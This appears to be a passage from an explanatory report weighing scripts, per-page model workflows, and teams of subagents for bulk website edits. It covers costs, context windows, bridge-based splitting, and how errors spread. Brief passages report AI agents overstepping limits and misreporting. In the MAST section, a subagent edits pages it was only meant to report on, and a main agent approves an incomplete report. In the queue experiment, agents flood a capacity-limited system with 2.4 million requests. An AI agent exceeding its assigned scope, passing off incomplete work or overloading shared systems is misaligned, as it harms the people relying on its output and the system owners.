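Job (b), the one-sentence summaries, needs a model call for every page, so r is no longer close to zero. If the workflow sends each page to the model with a short instruction, using 2,500 input tokens and 50 output tokens, each call costs $0.022. A subagent costs more because it also reads its own tool descriptions and goes through the loop more than once, so the earlier figure of $0.068 is still a reasonable assumption.

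The workflow costs $0.046 less per page than subagents. If building it costs $0.68, it breaks even at 15 pages, or at 341 pages if a $15 review is added. Without the review, all 800 pages cost $18.28, including the build, compared with $54.40 for subagents.

The subagents' higher quality may justify their extra cost. In the invented test described earlier, their share of acceptable summaries was two percentage points higher, which is 16 more good summaries on 800 pages. The subagents cost $36.12 more, so each extra good summary costs about $2.26. Having a person rewrite a bad summary costs $1 if it takes a minute at $60 an hour, but someone has to find the bad summaries first. For an internal index, the workflow looks like the better choice. For pages that customers read, someone may have to read every summary anyway, and the choice then depends mostly on how many need rewriting.

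Biricik, in *Bulk Python Beats Subagents for Repetitive 700+ Page Edits (Real Numbers)*, directly compares a script with subagents for adding a short answer of 40 to 60 words to the top of each page of his site. A Claude Code subagent did 99 pages in about six minutes, and he rated its writing as excellent, but it stopped when he reached his usage limit for the model. He then wrote a script of about 100 lines, which updated 611 pages in 2 minutes and 11 seconds.

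The script did a simpler job than the subagent. It chose a template based on words in the file's name, so every page with "video" in its name got the same claims with a different heading inserted. Biricik rated the result as "Good (80%)". The script also left errors such as "free free ai", which he removed with a second script. The code he shows skips any page without a main heading and gives no warning.

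He also overstates how much the script saved. He estimates that subagents would have needed more than six hours and about $6, but his rates of 16 pages a minute and $0.003 a page imply about 44 minutes and $2 for 700 pages. He estimates that the script took 30 minutes to write. If the break-even formula uses time instead of money, the script starts to save time after about 510 pages, so it saved roughly six minutes on 611 pages. An agent could have written the script faster, which would have increased the saving.

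Biricik tried only the two extremes. A workflow that called a model once per page might have kept most of the subagent's quality, because each answer would have drawn on the text of its own page. It might also have hit the same usage limit, though later if it used fewer tokens per page than the subagent.

### How often agents reuse their tools

An agent that saves a script for future jobs has to guess the value of N in the break-even formula, and the evidence suggests that it should guess low. In *CUAWright* (2026), an agent working at a simulated computer could write and save its own programs. It created 776 executable files and ran only 192 of them (24.7%) more than once. A single run can still be worthwhile if it covers many items. In one task, the agent wrote a program that combined a folder of images into one picture so that it could search them all at once for medical records.

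A study by Mak and colleagues suggests that a capable agent loses little by writing a new script for each task instead of saving tools for later ones. They gave agents a permanent folder and encouraged them to build tools for later tasks. Depending on the model and the type of work, the agents reused 44% to 100% of their tools in later tasks, but their scores were no better than with the command line alone. With GPT-5.5, calls to saved tools also failed more often than newly written commands.

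Many saved tools are too specific to the problem they were built for. *LLM Library Learning Fails* (2025) examines a system that proves mathematical theorems and stores small intermediate results for later proofs. The results were so specific that the system did not reuse them on other problems. *Beyond Static Tools* (2026) found a similar problem in scientific questions, where earlier methods produced long scripts that were mostly useful once or twice. Its own method breaks the work into basic operations, such as unit conversions, and many of those tools were used 10 to 50 times or more. The firm is therefore more likely to reuse a function that recognises dates than a script that edits this website.

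Unused tools also take up tokens. Anthropic counts about 55,000 tokens for the descriptions of 58 tools from five outside services, or nearly 1,000 each, before the agent has done any work. Loading descriptions only when needed saves most of these tokens, but the agent then has to find the right tool among many. Code also needs a secure place to run, with limits on the resources it can use, and Anthropic warns that this adds overhead that direct tool calls avoid.

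An agent should therefore usually count only the items in the job at hand. Job (a) easily has enough to justify a tool, since all 800 pages are there at the start.

*Harness as a Language* gives unusually explicit rules on when not to write a tool. Li and colleagues built JAZ, a small harness in which a main agent can write code, start subagents and give them tools. In one experiment, the main agent's instructions forbid it to write a tool that repeats an existing one, fits only one task's failure, doesn't work every time, or works properly only if the user understands how it works inside. The main agent must also record how often subagents use each tool and what errors occur, and remove any tool that isn't helping. The date script can meet the reliability rule only because it lists ambiguous dates instead of converting them.

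Under a separate instruction in JAZ, each agent should do its own work by answering directly if it can, otherwise writing a program if computation is enough, and working in several steps only if neither will do. This is close to the strict form of the least-agency rule, although it doesn't rank a script against a subagent.

Li and colleagues tested the rules about tools on 417 tasks that involve phone and computer apps. The main agent sent each task to a subagent, studied the failures and improved the instructions and tools for the next batch. It completed 74.2% of the tasks at an average cost of $20.90. Agents that solved each task without learning from earlier ones completed 67.5% for $10.20. A specialised system that improves only the instructions completed 74.9%, but cost $116.10. The main agent revised its instructions in all six runs and wrote tools in five. The researchers didn't test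 the improved instructions without the tools, so it's unclear how much the tools contributed.

The simulated university year gives clearer evidence for writing code, here to replace a fixed tool. On 207 tasks that depended on something the agent had seen long before, JAZ passed 72.5%. Letta, a system with a built-in search tool for old conversations, passed 61.5% to 66.6% at three to six times the cost. One exam question depended on a rule from a lecture 291 tasks earlier. A JAZ agent found the lecture by writing a few lines of code to search its full history for the rule's exact name. In one of the Letta runs, the search tool returned the exam question itself as the best match. The fixed tool left less to the model's judgement, but it couldn't require an exact phrase or exclude messages the agent could already see.

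## Which tasks gain from being split among agents

The main claimed benefit of subagents is that each starts with a fresh context window, since models tend to become less accurate as the window fills. The drawback is that information gets lost in the handoffs between agents. The experiments on this trade-off compare one agent with several, so they provide only indirect evidence about whether to use a script or a subagent.

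### What a fresh window gains and a handoff loses

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) uses information theory to make a theoretical case against splitting. It compares an agent that has the full context C with agents that work from messages M about it. If Y is the correct answer, the data processing inequality gives I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M), where I measures how much information one variable gives about another. The messages can lose information about the answer but can't add any. The agent with the full context can therefore do at least as well, since it could write the same messages for itself and work from those.

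*PACE* (2026) points out that the result holds only if the single agent and the group of agents have the same total number of reasoning tokens, and the single agent reasons as well over a long context as over a short one. The second condition often fails on long jobs.

In *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, Anchan and Sen (2026) work out when a fresh context window is worth the information lost in a handoff. Their example, which uses plausible but invented figures, is an agent that reconciles a ledger one transaction at a time, adding 400 tokens to its window with each transaction. An agent with a fresh window has about a 1% chance of an error on a transaction. If the same agent continues through the ledger, that chance rises to 5% by the 22nd transaction and 19% by the 100th. Each handoff adds a risk of about 2%, because the summary may omit something the next agent needs.

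On these figures, one agent is the better choice for ledgers of up to 21 transactions. For longer ledgers, a chain of agents that each handle one transaction is more likely to get everything right. But handing over after every transaction adds unnecessary risk. If each handoff adds h to the risk, each step adds k tokens, and each token of context adds λ to the risk, the best number of steps per agent on a long job is about √(2h/λk), or 4.5 here. For 100 transactions, the formulas give a single agent about a 0.002% chance of a faultless ledger, compared with 5% for a chain that hands over after every transaction and 16% for one that hands over after every five.

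Tran and Kiela's result is that one agent would outperform a team at every context length if accuracy didn't fall as the window filled. Much of the disagreement between supporters and critics of agent teams may therefore come from different assumptions about long contexts.

Anchan and Sen also ran a real ledger task with one language model. They measured how fast accuracy fell and how much a handoff reduced it, and predicted from these that a chain of agents would overtake a single agent at 10 transactions. The chain outperformed the single agent at 20, 50 and 100 transactions, and its success rate was within nine percentage points of the prediction each time. They ran nothing shorter than 20 transactions, so they didn't test the predicted crossing point.

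They add that a second agent is not essential when a job has several independent parts. A single agent that clears its context window between parts gets the same benefit. A workflow that sends each part to a model in a separate call does too, and it leaves far fewer decisions to a model than a team of agents does. A long job is therefore a reason to use fresh context windows, but not necessarily subagents.

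### Cutting a run at its bridges

Yuan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When to Use Subagents*, ask where in a run a split does the least harm. They draw the run as a graph with one point for each step. An arrow leads from step i to a later step t if the agent would do worse at step t without step i in its history. With Q as the expected return from the agent's action at step t, there is an arrow when

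Q(action | history without step i) < Q(action | history) − δ

where δ is the smallest drop that counts.

A bridge edge is an arrow whose removal splits the graph in two. Suppose an agent spends steps 1 to 3 finding the guarantee period in a contract and steps 4 to 6 rewriting a page. If the rewriting depends only on the answer from step 3, the arrow from step 3 to step 4 is a bridge, and another agent could do the rewriting from a one-line message. If step 5 also depends on the exact wording from step 1, there is no bridge between the halves, because removing either arrow leaves them connected.

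Splitting at a bridge reduces what Yuan and colleagues call the context cost, which counts the earlier material that an agent has to carry at each step. If step i adds c(i) tokens, the cost of a run of T steps by one agent is

C = Σ (t = 1 to T) Σ (i = 1 to t − 1) c(i).

A subagent's own steps add the same kind of load to its part of the task. The subagent also has to keep any information it imports from another part, from the step that needs it until its own part ends.

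Suppose each of the six steps adds 1,000 tokens. A single agent carries nothing at step 1, 1,000 tokens at step 2 and so on up to 5,000 at step 6, for a total of 15,000. If the task is split between two agents after step 3, each agent carries 0 + 1,000 + 2,000 = 3,000 tokens from its own steps. The second agent also carries the 1,000 tokens from step 3 through its three steps, which adds 3,000 and brings the total for both agents to 9,000.

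Their lemma proves that a cut at a bridge never raises the context cost. A single agent would carry steps 1, 2 and 3 through all the later steps, while the second agent carries only step 3 of those three. The same argument applies to each half in turn, so it covers any number of bridges.

The lemma compares one agent doing all the steps with several agents splitting the same steps, and it assumes that someone knows the whole run in advance. It also ignores compaction, which reduces a single agent's token use without subagents. It counts tokens but not mistakes. If step 5 needs the wording from step 1, a split still saves tokens, but the second agent may never realise that it lacks something.

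A bridge is a good place to start with a fresh context window, but doing so may not save time, because a bridge doesn't mean that two agents can work at once. In a run where each step depends only on the one before it, every arrow is a bridge and no steps can run in parallel.

### The SAIGE algorithm and its results

An agent can't see the whole graph until its run is over, so it has to predict where the bridges will be. Yuan and colleagues built SAIGE (Semantic-Aware Incremental Graph Evolution) to make this prediction during the run. After each step, SAIGE estimates which later steps will need the result. If exactly one will, it checks whether the arrow to that step is a bridge in the graph so far. If it is, SAIGE starts a subagent for the work beyond the bridge and waits for it to finish. If the subagent fails, the parent records what went wrong and tries again, up to a set number of times.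 If SAIGE finds no bridge, the parent continues alone.

Each agent stores its result when it finishes, and other agents look it up only when they need it. This keeps the result out of their context windows until then.

Yuan and colleagues compared SAIGE with a single agent and with three earlier multi-agent systems, TDAG, DynTaskMAS and Graph-of-Agents. All ran on the Codex harness, with at most four agents and one layer of subagents. They were tested on command-line tasks (Terminal Bench 2.1), building a complete code library from a written description (NL2Repo), writing research reports (Deep Research Bench II), and everyday tasks for a general assistant (AgentIF-OneDay).

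| Benchmark | Model | One agent | Three earlier systems | SAIGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal Bench 2.1 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 76.71 | 67.47 to 71.49 | 75.50 |
| Terminal Bench 2.1 | GPT-5.6 Luna | 77.11 | 69.07 to 73.09 | 75.10 |
| NL2Repo | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 48.74 | 41.04 to 47.37 | 49.23 |
| NL2Repo | GPT-5.6 Luna | 54.06 | 45.38 to 52.27 | 53.25 |
| Deep Research Bench II | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 51.49 | 48.40 to 54.43 | 55.23 |
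| Deep Research Bench II | GPT-5.6 Luna | 52.75 | 50.92 to 54.18 | 55.67 |
| AgentIF-OneDay | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 53.57 | 52.67 to 65.85 | 71.80 |
| AgentIF-OneDay | GPT-5.6 Luna | 62.25 | 62.83 to 67.18 | 74.36 |

With both models, every earlier system did worse than a single agent on the two coding benchmarks. SAIGE roughly matched the single agent. Its deficit on Terminal Bench with DeepSeek was about one attempt in 80, which could easily be chance. On research and everyday tasks, most of the teams did better than the single agent, and SAIGE gained 12 to 18 points on AgentIF-OneDay.

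Yuan and colleagues attribute the difference to how the steps in a run depended on each other. In a typical Terminal Bench run, many steps depended on much earlier ones, such as a file the agent had read near the start, while in a typical AgentIF-OneDay run, most steps depended only on the one just before. Teams also tended to deadlock on coding tasks, with agents waiting for each other in a circle. On research and everyday tasks, single agents more often stopped before finishing, having lost track of the work as their context windows filled.

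Token savings were much smaller than the six-step example suggests. SAIGE used 2% to 9% fewer input tokens than the single agent in five of the eight comparisons, and 5% to 13% more in the other three. On Deep Research Bench II, it wrote nearly three times as many output tokens as the single agent with both models. This isn't the equal-budget comparison Tran and Kiela describe, so some of SAIGE's gain there may come from extra work rather than from a good split.

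Adding agents did not reliably improve results. On AgentIF-OneDay with DeepSeek, SAIGE scored 62.46 with a limit of two agents, 71.80 with a limit of four and 64.02 with a limit of six. Input tokens rose from 165 million at the two-agent limit to 352 million at the six-agent limit. These tasks had 2.82 bridges on average, so cutting at every bridge gives just under four parts. That fits the peak at four, but four was also the default chosen after pilot runs, and a setting chosen that way is likely to score well.

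Teams with more layers of subagents also scored lower. With four agents, the AgentIF-OneDay score fell from 71.80 with one layer to 66.39 with two and 63.17 with three. On Deep Research Bench II, teams of six agents with two or three layers scored about 49, while an agent working alone scored 51.49. Fixing the division of work in advance lowered scores slightly on research tasks (from 55.23 to 54.98 with four agents) and more on the varied everyday tasks (from 71.80 to 68.93).

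Predicting bridges is still hard. On AgentIF-OneDay with DeepSeek, SAIGE's predictions had an F1 score of 0.66, where 1 would mean it found every real bridge and predicted no false ones. TDAG scored about the same, but SAIGE predicted fewer false bridges. A false bridge may leave an agent waiting for information that never comes. Avoiding false bridges seems to matter more than finding all the real ones, because performance per token was more closely related to the share of predicted bridges that were real than to the share of real bridges found.

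Splitting a task among agents can make it fail if the split misses a dependency, as happened in a Terminal Bench task to build the video game Doom for a simulated MIPS processor. The right build settings depended on how the simulator laid out its memory, but the split didn't account for this. The build agent kept adjusting settings that weren't the problem, while the test agent kept rebuilding and waiting for a working version. A single agent with the simulator's code still in its context window could have chosen the right settings before the first build.

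### The price of a team

Teams also tend to take steps that a single agent wouldn't, which the lemma doesn't account for. Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 each built 50 web applications, alone and as the leader of up to five subagents at once. Faults in the connections between parts lower the score, although the applications seem easy to divide because each has distinct parts, such as a database and an interface.

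The teams cost 1.8 to 5.1 times as much as the single agents. Only one of the four differences in score was statistically significant, a gain of 7.3 percentage points for the Sol team at medium reasoning effort. A single Sol agent at maximum effort scored 89%, against 84.9% for that team, but it cost $4.82 per application instead of $3.07 and took three times as long. Opus usually wrote down how the parts should fit together, then delegated to successive waves of builders and testers. At maximum effort, its teams took 2.3 times as long as a single agent.

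Most of the extra money paid for rereading, because each subagent's model had to process the specification and the subagent's own earlier work again at every call. At maximum effort, Opus's subagents read a median of 224 million stored tokens per application, compared with 55 million for the single agent. Vals AI ran each setup only once, so the smaller differences in score could be noise.

In *Do More Agents Help?*, Lin (2026) found a similar pattern with GPT-4.1, a 2025 model. When all systems had the same tools and rules for answers, five of six multi-agent systems scored 2.56 to 11.29 points below a single agent across ten benchmarks, and the sixth scored about the same as the single agent.

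Teams of agents get better results on open-ended searches. In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026), agents shared notes in a common folder while they worked on unfamiliar puzzles. A team solved as many puzzles as four times that number of agents working independently. Four communicating agents also produced a program for recognising handwritten digits in 1,957 bytes, compared with 2,461 for the best human entry. A breakthrough by one agent helped the rest, and it was obvious when one result was better than another. Independent agents may do better when computing power is limited or progress is hard to measure.

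How agents are organized also affects how well they perform. In *The New Science of Managing Agents*, Lattimer, Chong and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-6.1 Sol 23 hard research problems in mathematics. Independent agents solved 35%, a team of four solved 57%, and a system that explored alternatives and then had a team check each promising answer solved 78%. On other tasks, the scores of one group of ten agents and several separate teams differed by up to 13 points, and which arrangement did better depended on the task.

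### Searching for flaws and building a game

Two experiments in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) show the difference between parts that stand alone and parts that have to fit together. In one, agents looked for security flaws in 15 open-source projects. A team of 45 agents running on Claude Mythos Preview shared a forum, reviewed each other's findings and chose where to look. A separate agent decided which findings were new and valid. The comparison group consisted of independent agents, each assigned a section of code.

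The team found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, or 9.9 per million, and the independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million, or 3.2 per million. However, about half of the team's findings were outside the core directories where the independent agents were told to look. Without those, the team found roughly five flaws per million tokens, and Anthropic considers the two methods comparable on that basis. Much of the team's advantage came from being free to search outside those directories.

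Only 12 flaws were on both lists, and the independent agents found nine that the much larger team missed. Running both methods would have found more flaws than either did alone. Searching for flaws suits parallel work because an agent that misses one doesn't hinder another agent's search.

The independent agents worked much as they would if a script looped over a list of files and started an agent for each. The experiment therefore compared assigning agents fixed places to search with letting them choose where to search. Someone could have closed part of the gap by adding more directories to the list. Agents did the searching in both cases, so the result doesn't show how many flaws a fixed program would have found.

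In the other experiment, teams of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game for the browser. Agents submitted their changes as pull requests, which are proposals to add code to the shared version. As the teams grew, a smaller share of pull requests made it into the game, and the drop was steepest with the older models. Eighty agents on Opus 4.6 opened 980 pull requests and closed few of them. Many conflicted with each other, and the agents abandoned them.

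Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their proposals, but mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 often worked on shared files and still merged most of its changes. Assigning roles or appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference.

All the games were bad, with baffling interfaces and speeds people couldn't follow. Anthropic blames the models' poor taste. No single agent built the game for comparison, so we can't tell whether teamwork made it worse. But the experiment shows that a high completion rate can hide a lack of cooperation.

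### One agent for everyone or one agent each

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied a different kind of split, in which several people each have their own agent and the agents share a scarce resource. In 77 scenarios, it compared a coordinator, a single agent that served everyone, with a team of agents that each served one person and could message the others. The coordinator did better in all four environments.

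The largest gap was in a setting where 4 to 16 researchers shared an overnight token budget that was too small for all their jobs. With Opus 5, the coordinator achieved 64% of the best possible value and the team achieved 30%. With Sonnet 5, the figures were 32% and 12%. In larger teams, many agents never did anything. With Sonnet 5, the share that acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen.

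When four agents had to get repairs into a shared program before a deadline, teams achieved 81% of the best possible value with Opus 5 and 78% with Sonnet 5, while the coordinator achieved 92% and 93%. In a fully booked clinic, where an urgent patient could get in only if a routine one moved, Paliskara and colleagues found that the gap between coordinator and team depended on how the information arrived. When each patient's facts came in over several calls, GPT-5.6 Sol's coordinator succeeded in 92.6% of cases and its team in 56.9%. When all the facts came in one call, the coordinator succeeded in 96.8% and the team in 92.8%.

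More communication wasn't always better. Opus 5's clinic teams did better without direct messages (81.0%) than with them (69.5%), since they could still read shared patient notes. Clear instructions helped more. With rules to book urgent patients on the same day, act on what any caller says and book before the call ends, the Opus 5 team reached 95.3%, against 84.3% for the coordinator. The researchers tested those rules on the team, so its lead may come more from the rules than from having many agents.

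The remaining environment involved group orders and bookings. One person made a particular request, such as ordering only a side dish, and the coordinator honoured it about twice as often as the team did. The request had nearly always reached the agent that placed the order, but often that agent hadn't read it yet. The researchers then reran failed Opus 5 orders. Agents honoured the request in 45.5% of reruns with no changes, 47.4% of those where only a lead agent could place the order, and 73.1% of those where a fixed check blocked the order until the agent had read its messages.

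That last comparison supports the least-agency rule, because a few lines of ordinary code helped more than giving one agent authority over the others. The token budget supports it too. To score the teams, Paliskara and colleagues used a program that tried every combination of jobs and picked the most valuable set that fitted the budget. The program had the jobs' values, but the agents had to infer them from what people said about their deadlines. A sensible arrangement might therefore use a model to judge how much each job matters and a script to divide the budget.

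The agents in *Worse Together* served people with competing wishes, while subagents normally share the main agent's goal. The paper is therefore weaker evidence about delegation within one person's job than the experiments on coding and research tasks. Several of the failures it reports could still occur among subagents, particularly acting before a message arrives.

### Scripts and the search for contradictions

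A script suits separable work whose steps someone can write down in advance, like the date conversion, while a workflow with one model call per part suits the summaries. Similarly, Yuan and colleagues gave the DeepSeek-V4-Pro agents in their experiment a script that sends an image to another model, because DeepSeek-V4-Pro can't read images. Subagents are worth considering when the parts are separable and each needs several steps that nobody can predict.

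Teams of agents have trouble with tasks whose parts are closely connected, but a script can often handle them. It can, for example, store the guarantee period from every page and compare them all without summarising the pages or filling a context window. A script is hard to write when nobody knows beforehand what to compare. If the parts of such a task are also closely connected, as in many coding tasks, the evidence favours one agent working alone.

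Job (c), finding and resolving contradictions, combines work that can be split among agents with work that can't. Agents can read separately, since one can note the promises made on page 412 without having seen page 3, but they can't divide up the comparison because any page might contradict any other.

At 2,400 tokens per page, the whole site comes to 1.92 million tokens. If one agent opened the pages one at a time and kept them all in its window, it would process about 769 million tokens over the run, assuming a window could hold them. Eight subagents with 100 pages each would process about 97 million in total. A workflow that sends each page to a model once would process 1.92 million, plus a short instruction for each call.

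The subagents would also miss connections between pages. If the main agent divides the pages at random, two conflicting pages have only a 12% chance of going to the same subagent. If they go to different subagents, the main agent has to find the conflict from their reports, and groups of agents often overlook a fact that only one member holds. Grouping the pages by product would help catch conflicts over product guarantees, but not conflicts over a returns policy that applies to every product.

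It therefore makes more sense to split the reading among agents and keep the comparison in one place. The table suggested earlier for prices and guarantee periods could list every promise on the site, along with its product, type, exact sentence and page address. At three promises per page and 40 tokens each, the table would come to 96,000 tokens, a twentieth of the site. A script can mark the rows where numbers disagree, and the main agent can then read the rest for conflicts in wording.

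The table is still a kind of handoff, so it can lose information. A model may record "two years" but leave out an exception for batteries in the next paragraph. The table includes each page's address, so the agent can reopen the page before reporting a contradiction, but it can't check a promise that was never recorded. Someone should compare a sample of pages with their rows before relying on the result.

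Subagents may be useful after that. Suppose the table shows three different guarantee periods for one product across 30 pages. A read-only subagent could read all 30 pages in a fresh context window, work out which ones refer to the same model and sale date, and report the real conflicts with the sentences that support them. Delegating dozens of such groups keeps hundreds of pages out of the main agent's window, but if there are only two or three, the main agent can read the pages itself.

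## How errors arise and spread in scripts and in teams of agents

The search for contradictions could involve five handoffs before the firm sees a result if separate agents read the pages, fill the table, group the rows, check each group and write the report. If each handoff succeeds 95% of the time, all five succeed about 77% of the time (0.95⁵). With 20 handoffs, the figure falls to 36%. These figures assume that failures are independent and nobody checks the work between steps. Neither assumption usually holds, and the consequences differ between scripts and teams of agents.

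### Shared failures and imperfect checks

If five handoffs each succeed 95% of the time, all five succeed on 95% of jobs when they always fail on the same jobs, but on only 75% when no two fail on the same job. In general, if each of m steps succeeds with probability p, they all succeed with probability at least 1 − m(1 − p), or zero if that is negative. Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, notes that this guaranteed minimum is often useless because it is zero whenever average reliability is below 1 − 1/m. For five steps, it reaches zero at 80% reliability, where the formula for independent failures still gives 33%.

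Bhardwaj also tested the independence assumption by having one copy of a model hand work to another. Both copies failed on 90% of the missions on which either failed. The second copy may have failed some of these missions because it received faulty work from the first.

An overlap that large makes chains more reliable and backups less useful. Suppose each copy fails on 5% of missions. With a 90% overlap, both fail on 4.7% of missions and at least one fails on 5.3%. A chain that needs both copies to succeed therefore works on 94.7% of missions, compared with 90.3% if their failures were independent. But if the second copy is a backup for the first, the pair fails on 4.7% of missions, 19 times the 0.25% expected with independent failures.

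Checks make a chain only somewhat more reliable. If a check catches 80% of failures and the agent repairs half of those, each step's reliability rises from 95% to 97%, and the five-step chain's rises from 77% to 86%. A repair rate of one half is realistic. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) studied ten agents on command-line tasks and found that they nearly always checked their work. When a check signalled an error, it was right 93% of the time. Yet the agents repaired only 49% of the faulty solutions their checks had correctly flagged, and the checks missed many other errors.

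When a script converts dates on 800 pages, a failure on page 12 has no effect on page 13, so the work is not a chain of 800 steps. The same is true when 800 subagents convert one page each. For such work, the important question is whether the errors have a common cause.

### Forty wrong pages

Suppose the date script gets 40 of the 800 pages wrong in the same way because they have an odd layout. A person then reads a random sample of 50 finished pages. The chance that the sample includes none of the 40 is C(760, 50)/C(800, 50), or about 0.07, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k pages from n. The person therefore has about a 93% chance of seeing the mistake, and one correction to the script then repairs all 40 pages.

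Suppose instead that subagents do the work and make 40 unrelated errors, such as a skipped date on one page and a mistyped year on another. The same sample will contain 50 × 40/800 = 2.5 of them on average, so about 37 will remain after the person corrects those. The sample shows roughly how common the errors are, but not where the rest are. To find them, the person would have to read the remaining 750 pages, which takes about two hours at ten seconds a page.

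The script's advantage shrinks if its error affects fewer pages. If only 8 pages have the odd layout, a sample of 50 has a 40% chance of including at least one of them. The person checking the sample also has to recognise that the mistake has a general cause. When 40 pages are wrong, someone who finds one and corrects it by hand leaves the other 39 wrong.

Uniform errors are much worse when pages are published before anyone reads them. Suppose a script that generates 800 pages has a 5% chance of containing a fault that spoils every page, while subagents reliably spoil 5% of the pages. Both methods produce 40 wrong pages on average, but the script produces either none or 800. Reading one page before publication would reveal the script's fault but would probably miss the subagents' errors.

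A script's speed leaves less time to catch its errors. At the rates Biricik recorded on his own site, a script would finish 800 pages in about three minutes and a subagent in about 48 minutes. A person who checks after five minutes could stop the subagent near page 80, but the script would already have finished.

Correcting the script may not undo the damage either. If it has rewritten every 03/04/2026 as "4 March 2026", the new pages don't show which dates were ambiguous, so the firm needs the old versions. A trial run on a copy removes most of this risk, but it helps less with subagents that make scattered errors, because ten correct pages are weak evidence that the other 790 are correct.

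Subagents' errors are usually at least partly related, because the subagents tend to run on the same model and receive similar task messages. An unclear instruction can therefore mislead all of them in the same way. The firm then has no line of code to correct, so it has to reword the message and may have to pay to have all 800 pages processed again.

### Errors in five team structures

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with four kinds of team, but not with a script. They tested 260 combinations of model, agent structure and benchmark, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with GPT-5 among the strongest. The six benchmarks covered web research, financial analysis, planning in Minecraft, office work, software repair and command-line tasks. The single agent and the teams all had the same tools, prompts and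 total reasoning budget.

In the independent structure, agents worked separately and a final step joined their outputs without comparing them. In the centralized structure, a coordinator assigned the work and checked the results. In the decentralized structure, agents debated each other. The hybrid structure combined a coordinator with direct messages between agents.

| Structure | Mean success | Error amplification in the trace | Failure rate relative to one agent |
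|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 46.6% | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 17.2 | 1.18 |
| Decentralized | 47.7% | 7.8 | 0.98 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 5.1 | 1.03 |
| Centralized | 46.3% | 4.4 | 1.01 |

The third column is an estimate, based on the tokens in each run's record, of how much extra work coordination failures caused. The figure of 17 for independent agents doesn't mean they failed 17 times as many tasks, which would be impossible because a single agent already failed 53% of them. Kim, Gu and colleagues put the ratio of failed tasks at only about 1.1 to 1.3. The last column, calculated from their mean success rates, shows an even smaller difference for the three structures whose agents communicated.

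Error amplification also had no significant effect of its own on performance once the analysis accounted for other measures, such as how efficiently a team used its turns. The amplification figures support the ranking of team structures by how well they contain errors, but they can't be used to predict how many tasks a particular team will fail.

Checking reduced factual errors. Teams in which the members or a coordinator checked the agents' reasoning made 22.7% fewer errors than a single agent on average, and 31.4% fewer in financial analysis, where numbers are easy to verify. Independent agents made 4.6% more. The centralized structure was especially good at preventing agents from leaving out facts established earlier, with an omission rate of 8.3%, compared with 15.8% to 25.2% for a single agent.

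However, these gains didn't raise the centralized teams' mean success, presumably because coordination used up much of a fixed budget. A centralized team took 27.7 turns on average, compared with 7.2 for a single agent. Communication also caused failures, such as misread messages and conflicting assignments. These made up 12.4% of the errors or cases counted in the hybrid structure and 1.8% in the centralized one.

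The independent structure did badly partly because its final step didn't take a vote among the agents' answers. The firm could avoid this problem without adding another agent by using a short script that compares the answers and lists the disagreements.

### Mistakes that nobody corrects

MAST, a catalogue published by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2025, describes how teams of agents fail. According to *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026), it draws on more than 1,600 annotated runs from seven software frameworks and lists 14 kinds of failure in three groups. Annotators agreed closely on how to apply the categories, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement.

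The first group covers poor specification and agents disregarding the task's instructions, as when a subagent that should only report contradictions also edits the pages. The second covers failures between agents, such as withholding information or ignoring another agent's report. The third covers poor verification, as when the main agent approves a report that covers only half the site.

MAST is more useful for describing failures than for predicting them. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that a developer can't tell from a system's design which of MAST's 14 types of failure it is most likely to have. MAST therefore gives a main agent little help in deciding whether to delegate a particular job.

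Later work suggests that verification and correction are the main weaknesses. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST to runs by three newer models and found that incorrect verification separated failed runs from successful ones better than any other failure category. With Gemini 3 Flash, it appeared in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones. With Kimi K2, the figures were 83% and 43%.

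Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, examined 3,211 group discussions that ended in a wrong answer and 500 that ended in a right one. The agents ran on open-weight models of various sizes. About 91% of the successful discussions contained at least one error, and reasoning errors were equally common in both sets, at 35%. The sets differed in what happened next: agents kept to a wrong framing of the problem in 60% of failed discussions and 8% of successful ones, and agreed too early in 71% of failed discussions and 20% of successful ones.

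Many of these failures began in the second round, when agents first saw each other's answers. Enlarging the team from three to seven didn't significantly reduce failures, and larger teams more often dropped correct answers that only a minority of agents held. Giving agents a search tool helped far more, cutting the failure rate on two sets of questions from 74.6% to 36.4%. For the website, this suggests that letting the main agent reopen the original pages would help more than adding subagents to discuss what the pages probably mean.

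Finding the source of an error in a team is hard. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026) reviews methods for identifying the responsible agent and step, including some that change one step and replay the run. According to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), the best model scored only 11% on a benchmark of 148 annotated records of faulty runs. *MAESTRO* (2026) found that failed runs often finish without any error signal, and that different models attribute the same failure to different causes.

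Scripts can also fail silently. In Ni and colleagues' experiment, some programs returned wrong answers without an error. But rerunning a script on the same page normally reproduces the fault, so a person can trace it to a rule. A subagent may produce a correct page on the second run, which leaves the original error unexplained.

### Agents that make the same choice

Agents running on the same model vary less than the same number of people. In an early version of its game-building experiment, Anthropic started 30 agents at once, and 18 of them gave their branch (a separate line of changes to the code) the same name. In a writing workshop with no set subject, agents in several runs independently titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission".

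Agents can cause harm when they all use the same strategy. Anthropic had agents manage jobs for a system with limited capacity, with no other way to coordinate. The agents set up programs that requested a place in the queue 30 times a second. In one run, they sent 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117. Subagents could cause a similar jam if they all respond to a slow website by retrying at once. A script can also overload a website, but one line of code can limit how fast it sends requests.

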